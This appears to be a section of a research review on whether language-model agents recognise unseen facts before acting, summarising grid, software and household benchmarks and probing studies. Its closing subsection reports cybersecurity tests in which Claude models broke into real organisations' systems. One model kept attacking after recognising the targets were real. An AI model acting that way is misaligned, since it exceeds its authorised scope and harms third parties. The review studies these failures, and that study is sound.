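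*MNIST-PRO* (August 2026) comes closer to testing how agents explore a hidden layout. Agents move across a mostly hidden image of a handwritten digit to identify the digit. Claude-5-Fable uncovered between 77% and 82% of the strokes with few repeat visits. GPT-5.6-Terra had a revisit rate of 46.1% on the harder level, even with a map of where it had been. Redundant movement had therefore not disappeared from mid-2026 models, but the task requires agents to decide where to look, not whether a route is open.

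No published study appears to have tested how GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or other models of that generation plan routes through unseen walls or doors. The closest evidence still comes from the Coin Collector and household experiments by Huang and colleagues.

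## Whether models know what they have not seen: test questions and internal activations

An agent that plans to go through a door it has never seen may have wrongly classed the door as observed, or it may have registered the door as unseen and planned to use it anyway. The simulator rejects the move either way, but the remedies differ. An accurate record of past observations would correct the first error but would do little for an agent that already has the right information and does not act on it.

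Researchers look for a model's beliefs in two ways. They ask it test questions about the environment and compare its answers with the simulator's state, or they read its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

### Questions scored against the simulator

The grid part of *HalluWorld*, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 839 test questions on 33 levels built in MiniGrid. The model reads a description of what an agent has observed and answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no, a number or a coordinate. A program works out the correct answer from the simulator's complete state, so nobody has to judge the answers by hand. There are five types of question:

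- **Perceptual** questions ask what the current observation shows, such as how many blue balls are in view.
- **Memory** questions ask about earlier observations, such as the contents of a room the agent has left.
- **Causal** questions ask why something happened or what an action would do.
- **Uncertainty** questions ask about facts that the evidence may not settle.
- **Compound** questions require evidence from several rooms or visits.

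The uncertainty levels are the closest to the problem of unseen doors. In one, the agent is in a hub with four sealed rooms it has never entered, and a notice board describes their contents. In others, signposts display claims about rooms, and the notice board gives the signposts' accuracy as 80%, 50% or 20%. When there isn't enough evidence to answer a question, the correct answer is "can't determine".

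Some causal questions are about which cells the agent can cross. In a level called Flood Room, water advances one row per step, and the model has to predict which cells will still be passable at a later step. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on this level, while o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time and o4-mini 33.3%.

In one causal question, the model reads that the agent pushed a boulder aside and picked up a grey key from underneath. The agent then used the key to open a locked grey door and entered another room. When asked why the agent had been able to open the door, GPT-5.5 correctly mentioned the key. GPT-4o answered "pushed boulder", and o3-mini answered "door was unlocked".

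Both GPT-4o and o3-mini had correctly named the grey key when asked what was under the boulder, so they had kept track of it but failed to connect it with the door. The text said that the door had been locked, so o3-mini's answer contradicts a known fact rather than filling in missing information, although it could also be a clumsy description of the door after the key had turned. The false explanation did no harm here because the route had already succeeded, but it could do harm later if an agent saved it as a note and then planned to go through a similar door without a key.

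### Admitting ignorance in grids and in terminals

*HalluWorld* also has 529 questions about 110 software tasks. For these, the model reads up to 60,000 characters of commands and output from an agent working at a Linux command line. Liu and colleagues chose a weak agent, GPT-4o-mini, because they expected it to produce longer and messier records.

The table compares error rates in the two settings. All the models except GLM-5 and GPT-4o used extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

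| Model | Grid, all questions | Grid, uncertainty | Terminal, all questions | Terminal, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 0.3% | 10.2% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4% | 3.4% | 15.7% | 39.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 1.1% | 17.8% | 36.5% |
| GLM-5 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 0.5% | 38.4% | 47.1% |

Questions about uncertainty were the easiest type for most models in the grids but the hardest for nearly all of them in the terminal records, where they accounted for about 24 of GPT-5.5's 31 errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that abstaining is much harder for models in realistic settings.

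That may be true, but the questions differ in other ways too. The grid questions offer "can't determine" as an answer, which signals that the evidence may be insufficient. This probably helped GLM-5, which made no errors on the uncertainty levels but misread the current view in 19.8% of perceptual questions. The uncertainty levels also include some questions that the model can answer from the evidence, so the 0.1% is not purely an error rate for unseen facts.

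Another language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the terminal questions and their answers using the record and snapshots of the files. It also rated each question for difficulty and for whether it had a clear answer. Liu and colleagues kept only the questions it rated as hard and clearly answerable. This raises the error rates compared with the grids, where nobody filtered the questions for difficulty. If GPT-5.4 got an answer wrong, any model that disagreed with it would also be marked wrong.

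Some of the terminal questions may not test whether a model admits ignorance. Liu and colleagues print two examples of uncertainty questions, and the correct answer to both is "contradicted". One asks whether a program's saved output contains the results of training on a data file. The record shows that the program only counted the examples in the file and never trained on them, so a model that said it could not tell would be too cautious. GPT-5.5's error rate of 23.1% on such questions therefore cannot be read as the share of cases in which it claimed to know something it did not.

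Models with extended thinking could produce up to 16,384 tokens on the terminal questions, while the others had to answer within 256. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggerates the advantage of the thinking models. The limits do not explain why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so much worse on uncertainty questions about the terminal than on those about the grid, because both models had the larger limit. The answer format may contribute to this gap, since a program marks the answers and accepts only certain labels. Records longer than 60,000 characters were also cut in the middle, and errors on uncertainty questions became more common as the records grew longer.

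### Map format and misleading signs

A model can receive the same grid as a list of objects with their positions or as a map drawn in text characters. Most models made more errors with the map. GPT-4o's error rate was 6.8% with the list and 13.6% with the map, and GPT-5.5's was 1.1% with the list and 3.1% with the map. The comparison is approximate because some levels used only the list.

Most models had even higher error rates on a third format, which adds a history of earlier observations. GPT-5.5's rate was 21.3%. However, Liu and colleagues used this format for all the causal levels, the hardest in the benchmark, so the higher rates are weak evidence of whether a history helps or confuses the model.

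The grid levels also test how models handle written claims about the world, which should count for less than what the agent has seen. In one level, a signpost displays three false claims about a room the agent can see, and even strong models partly accepted them. In another, a river moves objects while a notice board still lists their original positions. Models tended to repeat those positions instead of working out where the objects had drifted. An agent could make the same kind of mistake by planning a route from an old notice.

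Liu and colleagues also argue that written rules can disrupt reasoning even when they are accurate. On one causal level, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% with an accurate one. But of the 15 model configurations tested, only five made more errors with the accurate board, while eight made fewer and two made the same number. When a false board replaced the accurate one, nine of the 15 made fewer errors. That is hard to explain if models simply trust what they read, although the questions may also have differed between the two levels. The results suggest that a notice board can either increase or reduce a model's errors.

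### Extended thinking

More thinking did not make models reliably better at recognising missing evidence. GPT-5.5 answered 80.8% of the terminal uncertainty questions correctly with reasoning off, 76.9% at the medium setting, 84.3% at the high setting and 78.6% at the highest. There were about a hundred such questions, so four percentage points is about four answers, and these differences may be little more than noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 58.7% without thinking to 64.4% with the most thinking. Thinking helped both models much more with perceptual questions. GPT-5.5 rose from 81.9% to 100% at the high setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.3% to 90.5% with the most thinking.

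On the grid levels, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on causal questions rose from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% with the most thinking. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to invent plausible steps. GPT-5.5's causal error rate stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% at every thinking setting, so this explanation does not fit all models.

### Answering along a route

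A planning agent comes across uncertainties while it is moving, rather than one at a time in a tidy description. To approximate this, Liu and colleagues recorded routes through 31 of the levels and asked questions along the way. In one condition, the model received the route as a conversation in which each action led to a new observation. In the other, it saw the same states without the navigation.

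Five of 12 models made significantly fewer errors in the conversation, and none made significantly more. GPT-5.5's error rate fell the most, from 40.7% to 27.4%. GPT-5.4-mini had generated the routes for every model, so the improvement did not come from choosing where to look. It may have come from seeing which actions led to which observations.

This experiment also casts doubt on the 0.1% error rate. On the uncertainty levels, GPT-5.5's error rate was 16.9 percentage points lower in the conversation than in the static condition, so it must have been wrong on at least 16.9% of the static questions. Yet it was almost perfect on these same levels in the main test. The states and the placement of the questions along the routes presumably caused the difference, so a near-perfect score on one set of questions about unseen facts does not carry over even to another set in the same levels.

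Errors also became more common towards the end of a route, especially in levels with many rooms, where the error rate rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points with each fifth of the route. *Theory of Space* (2026) describes a similar decline using a different method, in which the model writes out its whole map after each step of its own exploration. At first, the models were limited mainly by how well they perceived their surroundings. Later, their maps also became unstable, and the models lost spatial knowledge they once had.

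### Reading a map from activations

A model's answer depends partly on how the question is worded. Researchers can also get evidence without asking a question, by examining the model's activations. These are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes on to later layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each list has 2,880 numbers.

A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover a fact from such a list. If the list is *h*, the probe computes

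prediction = W × h + b

where the weights *W* and the constants *b* are fitted on examples in which the researcher knows the fact. To predict whether a cell is free, the probe gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. The researcher then tests it on new examples. If it does much better than a simple baseline, the activations contain the fact in an accessible form. The probe shows that the information is present, but whether the model uses it to choose an action is a separate matter.

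Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, applied linear probes to agents in a partly hidden 5-by-5 grid. The agent sees only the four neighbouring cells and has 24 steps to reach a goal. The researchers tested three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, and read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered.

One probe labelled each of the 25 cells as known free, known obstacle or not yet revealed. For the two larger models, it labelled about 96% to 98% of the cells correctly, compared with about 61% for a baseline that always chose the most common label at each position. Across all three models, it labelled the entire map correctly in 72% to 80% of cases, while the baseline never did. The activations therefore encoded the difference between cells the agent had seen to be free and cells it had not seen.

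This is limited evidence about memory, because the prompt at every step contained an up-to-date list of the known free cells and known obstacles. It also stated that an unknown cell "does not mean free and does not mean obstacle". The model only had to carry this information to the end of the prompt, whereas an agent with a long text history must work out for itself what it has and has not observed.

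### Good information and bad moves

Luo and colleagues then asked whether the models also represented which move was best. They defined the value of a move *a* from the current state *s* as

V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g)

where sₐ is the cell that the move leads to, *g* is the goal, and *d* is the length of the shortest route between them on the agent's current map. A shorter remaining route gives a higher value. In this calculation, any cell the agent has not seen counts as free.

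In one example, the agent is at [1,1] and the goal is three cells above it at [1,4]. The agent has just discovered that [1,2], the cell directly above it, is blocked. If the unseen cells on the way are open, going left or right would leave four moves to the goal, so each has a value of −4. Going down would leave six, so its value is −6. The model went right, which counts as correct.

The researchers trained a second linear probe on 1,200 maps to predict these values, then compared the best move according to its predictions with the move the model chose. The last two columns of the table show how often only one of these two moves was correct.

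| Model | Reached the goal | Runs with a loop | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 81.2% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% | 32.5% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1% | 41.6% | 34.2% | 0.2% |

The probe was nearly always right, even in states where the model chose poorly. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation and conclude that the models represent useful information about their options without reliably acting on it. They found a weaker form of this in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model chose the worse product while the probe chose the better one in 39.8% to 43.9% of the cases, and the reverse happened in 8.3% to 12.7%.

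The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on more than a thousand maps with the right answers, and the models had no such training. The probe may also combine separate facts about the agent's position, the goal and the obstacles into a ranking that the model never forms. Because the probe is linear, it can combine them only in limited ways, but that does not rule this out.

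Luo and colleagues found some evidence that the information can affect behaviour. They used the probe to identify the better move, then altered the activations in a later part of the calculation to favour it. On 100 new maps, success rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. They based the alteration on a separate analysis of how activations change when a free cell becomes blocked. Altering the activations along the direction the probe reads had weak and inconsistent effects, so information can be easy to read in one form and influence the choice in another. The method also replaced any proposed move into a known obstacle with the best valid move, which may account for part of the improvement.

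The definition of value seriously limits what the study can show about unverified assumptions, because the "correct" move is the one an agent would choose under the free-space assumption. A model that took a longer route through cells it had already seen, to avoid relying on unseen ones, would be marked wrong. The amount of looping suggests that few of the models' errors were cautious detours, but the study did not separate such detours from other errors.

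The probe's success also doesn't show that the models assume unseen cells are free. Luo and colleagues trained the probe to predict distances under that rule and did not compare it with probes trained under other rules, such as counting unseen cells as blocked. The study does show that these three models often failed to make good use of obstacles they already knew about. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B ran at low reasoning effort, so stronger models that reason at length may behave differently.

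### Measuring the gap between belief and action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied similar failures with nothing hidden. GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a single 9 by 9 map. At every step it received the whole map but no history.

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs with probes that gave a probability for each possible state, such as the agent's position and whether it had the key. They also used the moves the model usually chose to infer how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value between the best action under the estimated belief and the action the model took.

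Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the agent is next to the door and 0.2 that it is one cell further away. Next to the door, going right is worth 1 and going up is worth 0, and one cell further away these values are reversed. Going right is worth 0.8 on average and going up 0.2, so an agent that goes up has a belief-action gap of 0.6. Okcu and colleagues distinguish this gap from the value of knowing the exact state. An agent that knew the exact state would always get 1, which is 0.2 more than the best action under uncertainty gets on average. A planner could use that difference to decide whether to look before acting.

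Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, so its actions became more consistent with its estimated beliefs. The beliefs themselves became less precise, so a better estimate of the agent's location does not explain the improvement. A probe located the agent exactly in 34.8% of new states before reasoning, but in only 13.1% afterwards. One explanation for the drop is that by the end of its reasoning the model mostly encodes its next move.

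The inferred values are rough estimates. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in these estimates.

Okcu and colleagues took three decisions in which the model had tried to walk into a wall and asked it directly about the neighbouring cells. In all three cases it correctly reported that the direction it chose was blocked. A model can therefore give the right answer about a cell and still act as if the cell were passable. The cases do not show how common this is, because the researchers picked them from a small set of failures. Answering the question also required the model to process the map again, so the answer may reflect a fact that the model had not used when it chose the move.

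The team also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose an action. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the decisions for which the researchers also had the model's answers about the current state, the choice changed 682 times, but an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. Few of the changes in action, then, came from correcting a belief about the grid.

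The written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers added a sentence recommending the model's second choice, the model switched to that action in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. Pushing the activations towards a chosen action worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random change of the same size. Okcu and colleagues caution that other interventions might have worked better.

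### Wrong moves that fit a wrong map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* provides evidence for the opposite explanation, that bad moves follow from mistaken beliefs. It also tested GPT-OSS-20B with the whole grid visible, on maps from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. A probe reconstructed the map from the model's activations, and the researchers checked whether each move was good on the true map and on the reconstructed one.

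On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the reconstructed one. The share was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes. Many apparent planning errors might therefore be sensible moves based on an inaccurate picture of the grid.

However, the reconstructed map is an imperfect guide to the model's beliefs. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe labelled only 39.1% of cells correctly. A non-linear probe reached 75.7% but located walls poorly. Some wrong moves would also fit the reconstructed map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal on an open grid. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the true map and 82.5% on the reconstructed map. If the reconstructed map matched the model's beliefs, the moves should have fitted it better than they fitted the true map.

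The linear probe's low score also contrasts with the 96% to 98% that Luo and colleagues obtained. Their grids were much smaller, and their prompts listed the known cells by coordinates instead of drawing the map. Such details affect how accurately researchers can read a map from activations, so a poor probe result does not prove that the model lacks the information.

The goal-directedness study originally included partly hidden grids, in which every cell the agent saw stayed on the map. In early tests, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking did not walk into walls but also returned to known dead ends. Both models reasoned almost entirely about the next step from their current position and rarely about what they had done before. These informal observations suggest that some failures under partial observability occur because the model does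 not consult information already on the map.

### From an answer to a plan

A model may answer that it cannot tell what is behind a door and still plan to go through it. The test question points the model to the door, and in the grid part of *HalluWorld* it also offers an answer for insufficient evidence. A planning prompt asks for actions and offers no such option, so the model has to identify the uncertainty itself, decide that it matters, and choose an action that would reveal what is behind the door.

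Going through the door may also be the right decision if a wasted trip would take less effort than looking first. An agent whose plan relies on an unseen door may therefore be unaware of what it does not know, or it may be aware and have judged well how to act.

None of the studies described here tests the whole chain, from recognising that a fact is unseen to checking it before relying on it. The *HalluWorld* questions measure whether models recognise unseen facts, but the models do not choose where to go. Luo and colleagues hid parts of the grid and let the models choose their moves, but they did not record whether a model looked at an unseen cell before relying on it. The belief-action gap study compares answers with actions in the same states, but it has no hidden cells.

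The planning experiments by Huang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that models can tell which connections they have not observed. When the prompt forbade assumptions, the models almost never relied on an unobserved connection, so they must have been able to distinguish these from observed ones well enough to follow the instruction. The same models assumed many connections when the prompt told them to fill the gaps. The difference in that setting therefore came from how they used the information, not from an inability to recognize that some was missing.

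Research outside navigation also finds that recognising a gap and dealing with it are different abilities. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) scores agents separately on whether they identify missing or conflicting information, use tools to resolve it and tell the user about any remaining doubt. Some agents with high accuracy recognised a conflict while working but gave a wrong final answer that did not mention it.

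Even an intention to explore may have little effect. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models choosing experiments often wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to explore. How strongly they expressed this did not correlate with how novel or rare their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. The paper attributes this to a lack of ability, since the models did try to explore. When a model had a tool that estimated uncertainty, all three correlations became positive. Finding a door is a different task, but an agent in a building could also decide to look around and then look in the wrong place.

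A direct test would hide whether two rooms are connected and run two copies of the same model from the same history. One copy would say whether the connection exists, and the other would plan without being asked, so that the question could not influence the plan. If the plans mostly relied on connections that the first copy called undetermined, the fault would lie in how the model uses what it knows. If the first copy claimed to have seen those connections, the model would have a false belief about what it had seen.

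## Recorded failures in household, software and team tasks

Researchers also collect runs in which an agent did not complete its task, check what it had seen at each point, and classify what went wrong. These studies cover shopping apps, medical records, kitchens and teams of agents. In software tasks, agents more often make assumptions about the contents of a file than about physical facts such as the position of a door.

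### Acting before reading

Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, examined failures in ALFWorld and in AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday applications, such as email, a calendar and a shop. In AppWorld, the agent writes short Python programs that call the applications' functions. The study concentrates on write actions, which change something in the environment, such as placing an order or deleting a payment card. It distinguishes two ways in which such an action can lack support:

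- **Incomplete:** the agent had not obtained some information that the action needed.
- **Overlooked:** the agent had already received the information, and the action contradicted it.

Unverified assumptions fall under the first heading, and misreading and forgetting fall under the second. The table shows how the study classified 30 randomly chosen failures from each benchmark. The agent was always GPT-5-mini using ReAct, a loop of written reasoning and actions.

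| Category | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 11 (37%) | 8 (27%) |
| Overlooked | 10 (33%) | 20 (67%) |
| Other | 9 (30%) | 2 (7%) |

Jiang and colleagues found two recurring patterns among the incomplete cases. In one, the agent finds a note, document or record and acts on what it expects to be inside. In the other, it uses only the functions it already knows. For example, an agent told to delete a payment card from every application deletes it from one and assumes no other application stores it.

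The first pattern can be worked through with a note that appears in one of the study's prompts. The note lists films. Each title has its own line, with the director and the genre on separate lines below. Suppose a user asks the agent to text a friend the films by David Fincher, and the agent has found the note but not opened it:

1. The agent assumes that every line has the form "title - director".
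2. It writes a program that finds the lines containing "David Fincher" and keeps whatever comes before the dash.
3. Two lines match, and both read "- director: David Fincher". Nothing comes before the dash, so the program returns two empty titles.
4. The program joins them with a comma and sends the message. The phone application reports success.

Like the plan to fetch the slippers, this plan is coherent but rests on a false assumption. Here the case for looking first is much stronger, because reading the note takes one call and changes nothing, while the agent cannot take back a message. The false assumption is also harder to notice. In Coin Collector, a wrong connection nearly always led to a rejected move before the plan ended, but a phone application accepts any text, so the agent gets no error message that would prompt it to replan.

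### What the labels can establish

These records show that agents in software tasks do act on facts they have not read, and what form the mistake takes, but not how often it happens. GPT-5-mini solved 63.7% of AppWorld's ordinary test tasks and 42.0% of its harder ones. If the 30 failures are typical, incomplete information was the main cause of failure in about 13% of all runs on the ordinary tasks or 21% on the harder ones. The figure for ALFWorld, where the agent solved 70.6% of tasks, is about 8%.

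These figures are rough, because 11 cases out of 30 are compatible with a true share from 22% to 54%. The study labelled only failures, so the figures also leave out runs in which the agent assumed a format and happened to be right. Benchmark designers choose tasks for their difficulty, so the mix of errors on real users' requests may be quite different.

The labels are uncertain. For AppWorld, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 read each run and a report of its failed checks, then chose from seven labels and named one as the primary cause. The "incomplete" category combines two of these labels, one for agents that never fetched the information and one for agents that assumed a value or format they had not seen.

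Whether an error is labelled "incomplete" or "overlooked" depends on whether the fact appears anywhere in a long log. In one of the study's examples, an agent uses the field name "card_id" when the real name is "payment_card_id". If the documentation had shown the real name 40 steps earlier and the annotating model missed it, the model would record a forgotten fact as an unread one. Correcting three such mistakes would lower the AppWorld share from 37% to 27%. Jiang and colleagues report no comparison with human labels, which would show how common these mistakes are.

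For ALFWorld, a script assigned the labels by matching fixed phrases in the log. The script makes no errors of judgement, but its labels follow the definitions less closely. A run counts as incomplete if the agent never saw the object it needed, or saw only one of the two it needed. An agent that searched carefully until it ran out of steps therefore gets the same label as one that looked in a single drawer and gave up. A run counts as overlooked if the agent saw the object but did not pick it up, treat it as required or put it in the right place. The script has no label for poor reasoning, which helps to explain why only two failures were labelled "other". The shares of ALFWorld failures under each label indicate how far the agent got, but are weak evidence of what it had assumed.

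Logs are even weaker evidence of why agents fail. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents skip reading when training has made them confident about what they would find. The logs contain no measure of confidence, and they cannot show what the same agent would have done with different training. To learn why a run failed, a researcher has to change something and run it again, for example by printing the note in the prompt. The study's remedy, in which a second model checks each write action before it takes effect, comes closer to such a test.

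### Objects that the scene rules out

In AppWorld the agent had not yet read the note. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, studied household planners whose prompt lists every object in the scene, with its current state and the states it can take. The model must turn an instruction into formal goals, such as "the book is on the shelf", from which other software would plan the actions. If the goals include a dishwasher that is not on the list, the model has invented an object despite evidence that it is absent.

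The researchers made four kinds of change to existing tasks:

- They added an absent object to the instruction, such as a printer that the robot should avoid.
- They removed an object that the task required from the scene.
- They renamed the objects in the scene, for example from "bucket" to "pail".
- They replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that the task became impossible.

The table shows the percentage of the objects in the models' goals that were not in the scene, for six of the models in VirtualHome, a household simulator.

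| Model | Original task | Absent object added | Object removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |

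In one case, the model was told to put the books into a carton, and the scene contained a carton but no books. The model produced goals for "book 1" and "book 2", with correctly formatted identifiers. In another case, the scene had neither soap nor a washing machine, and the model invented only the washing machine.

A model that writes "bucket" when the scene contains a pail has used the wrong name for an object that exists. This would stop the software from working, but it is not a false belief about the kitchen. Renamed objects like this account for much of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's totals.

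The user's mention of the missing books also gave the models a reason to refer to them. Similarly, an instruction to put the knives in the dishwasher implies that there is a dishwasher. When the scene does not contain one, the instruction conflicts with the scene, and the models often relied on the instruction. The sensible answer was an empty list of goals or a refusal. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to recognise when a task is impossible.

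Feedback did not fully stop models from inventing objects. After Gemma-2-9B was told which objects it had invented, 38.2% of the objects it used for unrelated scenes were still not in them. More reasoning did not reliably help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of invented objects for unrelated scenes was 18.4% with thinking off, half its rate with thinking on.

Invented states were much rarer than invented objects. With unrelated scenes, invented states made up 1.4% of the states in GPT-4o's goals and 15.0% in Gemma-2-9B's, the highest rate in VirtualHome. The study's changes affected only objects, so they did little to provoke errors about states.

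Results differed in the BEHAVIOR simulator, where the instructions describe the steps in more detail. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented no objects for unrelated scenes, but Gemma-2-9B's rate of inventing them rose to 73.1%. All these models date from 2024 and 2025.

A model can also be wrong without inventing anything. One model was told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had only a shower, and it set the goal of turning on the shower. The measure counts no error here because the model used only objects in the scene.

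### Losing track of the current state

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) classified 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The agents handled airline bookings, shop orders, computer files, customer-service data and medical records. For each run, the researchers labelled the first mistake that the agent did not correct, since one early error can cause many later ones.

Two of their categories concern exploration. In one, state awareness failure, the agent is wrong about where it is. In the file tasks, agents often mistook which folder they were in and ran commands in the wrong place. This caused 23% of the file-task failures with GPT-4.1, 29% with GPT-4.1 mini and 10% with o3. There were few runs, and GPT-4.1's 23% is three of 13 failures.

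DeepSeek-Flash made a similar mistake in Coin Collector, where it often recorded the wrong room as the agent's location. In both environments, the agent could have worked out its position from its earlier moves, so it had lost track of a fact rather than assumed one. In either case, the next command relies on a false location.

The medical tasks contain a clearer case of an unverified assumption. By default, the tool that retrieves a patient's records returns only some of them. Agents often assumed this partial list was the whole history, though nothing in the tool's response supported that, and planned their next steps from it. Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the medical failures were failures to find all the necessary information, and Song and colleagues describe the incomplete history as a common type.

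The researchers then changed the tools in all five settings. The changes included making the medical tool report how many records existed and how many the agent had received. With GPT-4.1, failures to find the necessary medical information fell from ten to none. This drop is better evidence of what caused the failures than the original logs are. Four runs then failed because the extra data exhausted the agent's turn or token limit.

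Missing information was a minor problem outside the medical tasks. Only six of GPT-4.1's 42 failures in the other four settings concerned exploration. In most of the rest, the agent had the information it needed but miscalculated, broke a rule or ignored an instruction, or it ran out of turns or tokens.

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested plans for 100 cooking tasks with nothing hidden. The prompt describes all the objects, their locations and states, and the conditions and effects of every action. A program then runs the plan and tracks the kitchen's state. Errors therefore come from how the model uses known facts, including the effects of its own earlier steps.

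The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced an error-free plan for only 17 of the 100 tasks. Among errors that stopped an action, the most common was ignoring the robot's physical limits. For example, a plan would have the robot pick up an egg while holding a bowl, although the prompt states that it can hold only one thing. Other plans tried to open a fridge that was already open or take an object from a place where the object no longer was. Only a small share of the errors involved invented objects. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort, so its 13 error-free plans probably understate what it can do.

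The study also counts latent failures, in which every action is possible but the result is bad. For example, a robot cuts raw chicken on a board and later cuts salad vegetables on the same board without washing it. The plan relies on the board being clean, which was true at the start but not after the robot cut the chicken. Between 29% and 56% of plans contained at least one latent failure.

When GPT-5.4 received the updated state after each action, attempted impossible actions fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per task, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback does not reveal latent failures, while the extra actions create more chances for them. Checking the environment after every step, which worked well in Coin Collector, protects an agent only against problems that the observation reveals.

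Two people independently sorted the latent failures by cause, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.716 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed mainly about whether a model had failed to follow the spread of contamination or had ignored an unstated kitchen rule. Since even people who can discuss their definitions disagree on such cases, the labels from a single model in AppWorld deserve at least as much caution.

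### Food in the kitchen

Agents in a team also have to make assumptions about one another. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoBel-World, in which each agent keeps a written record of its beliefs about the house and about its teammate's beliefs. Two agents, Alice and Bob, search rooms for objects such as fruit and bread and carry them to a bed.

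In one logged failure, Bob predicts that Alice will explore the kitchen. He reasons that kitchens are "commonly associated with food items", so going there should raise the chance of finding what they need. Wang and colleagues classify this as an error because the simulator places objects in rooms at random and nothing in the task suggests that food is more likely to be in the kitchen.

In this case the agent does lack information, and it fills the gap with a prior from ordinary houses. It is less clear whether this does harm. If every unexplored room is equally likely to contain food, the kitchen is as good a place to start as any other room at the same distance. The prior does harm if the agent walks past nearer rooms to reach the kitchen, or keeps searching it after finding nothing. Bob's prediction may be right, because Alice runs on the same kind of model and could share his expectation.

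Three other logs show different faults. In the first, the model reads a message in which Alice says she will explore the office and carry objects to the bed, and concludes that she believes the bed is in the office. In the second, Alice decides to explore the office although she has just noted that Bob was last seen there. In the third, Bob announces a plan to put a loaf of bread into an orange. The researchers give one example of each fault and no counts, so the logs do not show which is most common.

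### A false premise in the instructions

The people running a set of cybersecurity tests gave the models a false belief about their environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. In the three cases that Anthropic disclosed first, the task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In all four, the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

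Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The security company Sophos summarises how three of them reacted. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it had reached real systems but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that it was on the open internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model concluded that the target was real and stopped.

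Only the second of these failures came mainly from a mistaken belief. Opus 4.7 had reached the right conclusion and carried on anyway, so a more accurate picture of its environment would not have been enough to stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly identifies motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task as two problems with the models' behaviour.

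A premise supplied in an agent's instructions differs from one the agent invents. An agent that plans to use a door it has not seen is relying only on its own expectations, and it could have looked first. An agent told that a network is simulated is not making an unverified assumption when it starts work. If the network is real, the people who wrote the instructions are responsible for that error. The agent makes its own mistake later, if it sees contrary evidence and gives it too little weight. An agent that invents facts needs to check them before relying on them, while one given a false premise needs correct instructions and a readiness to let observations override them.

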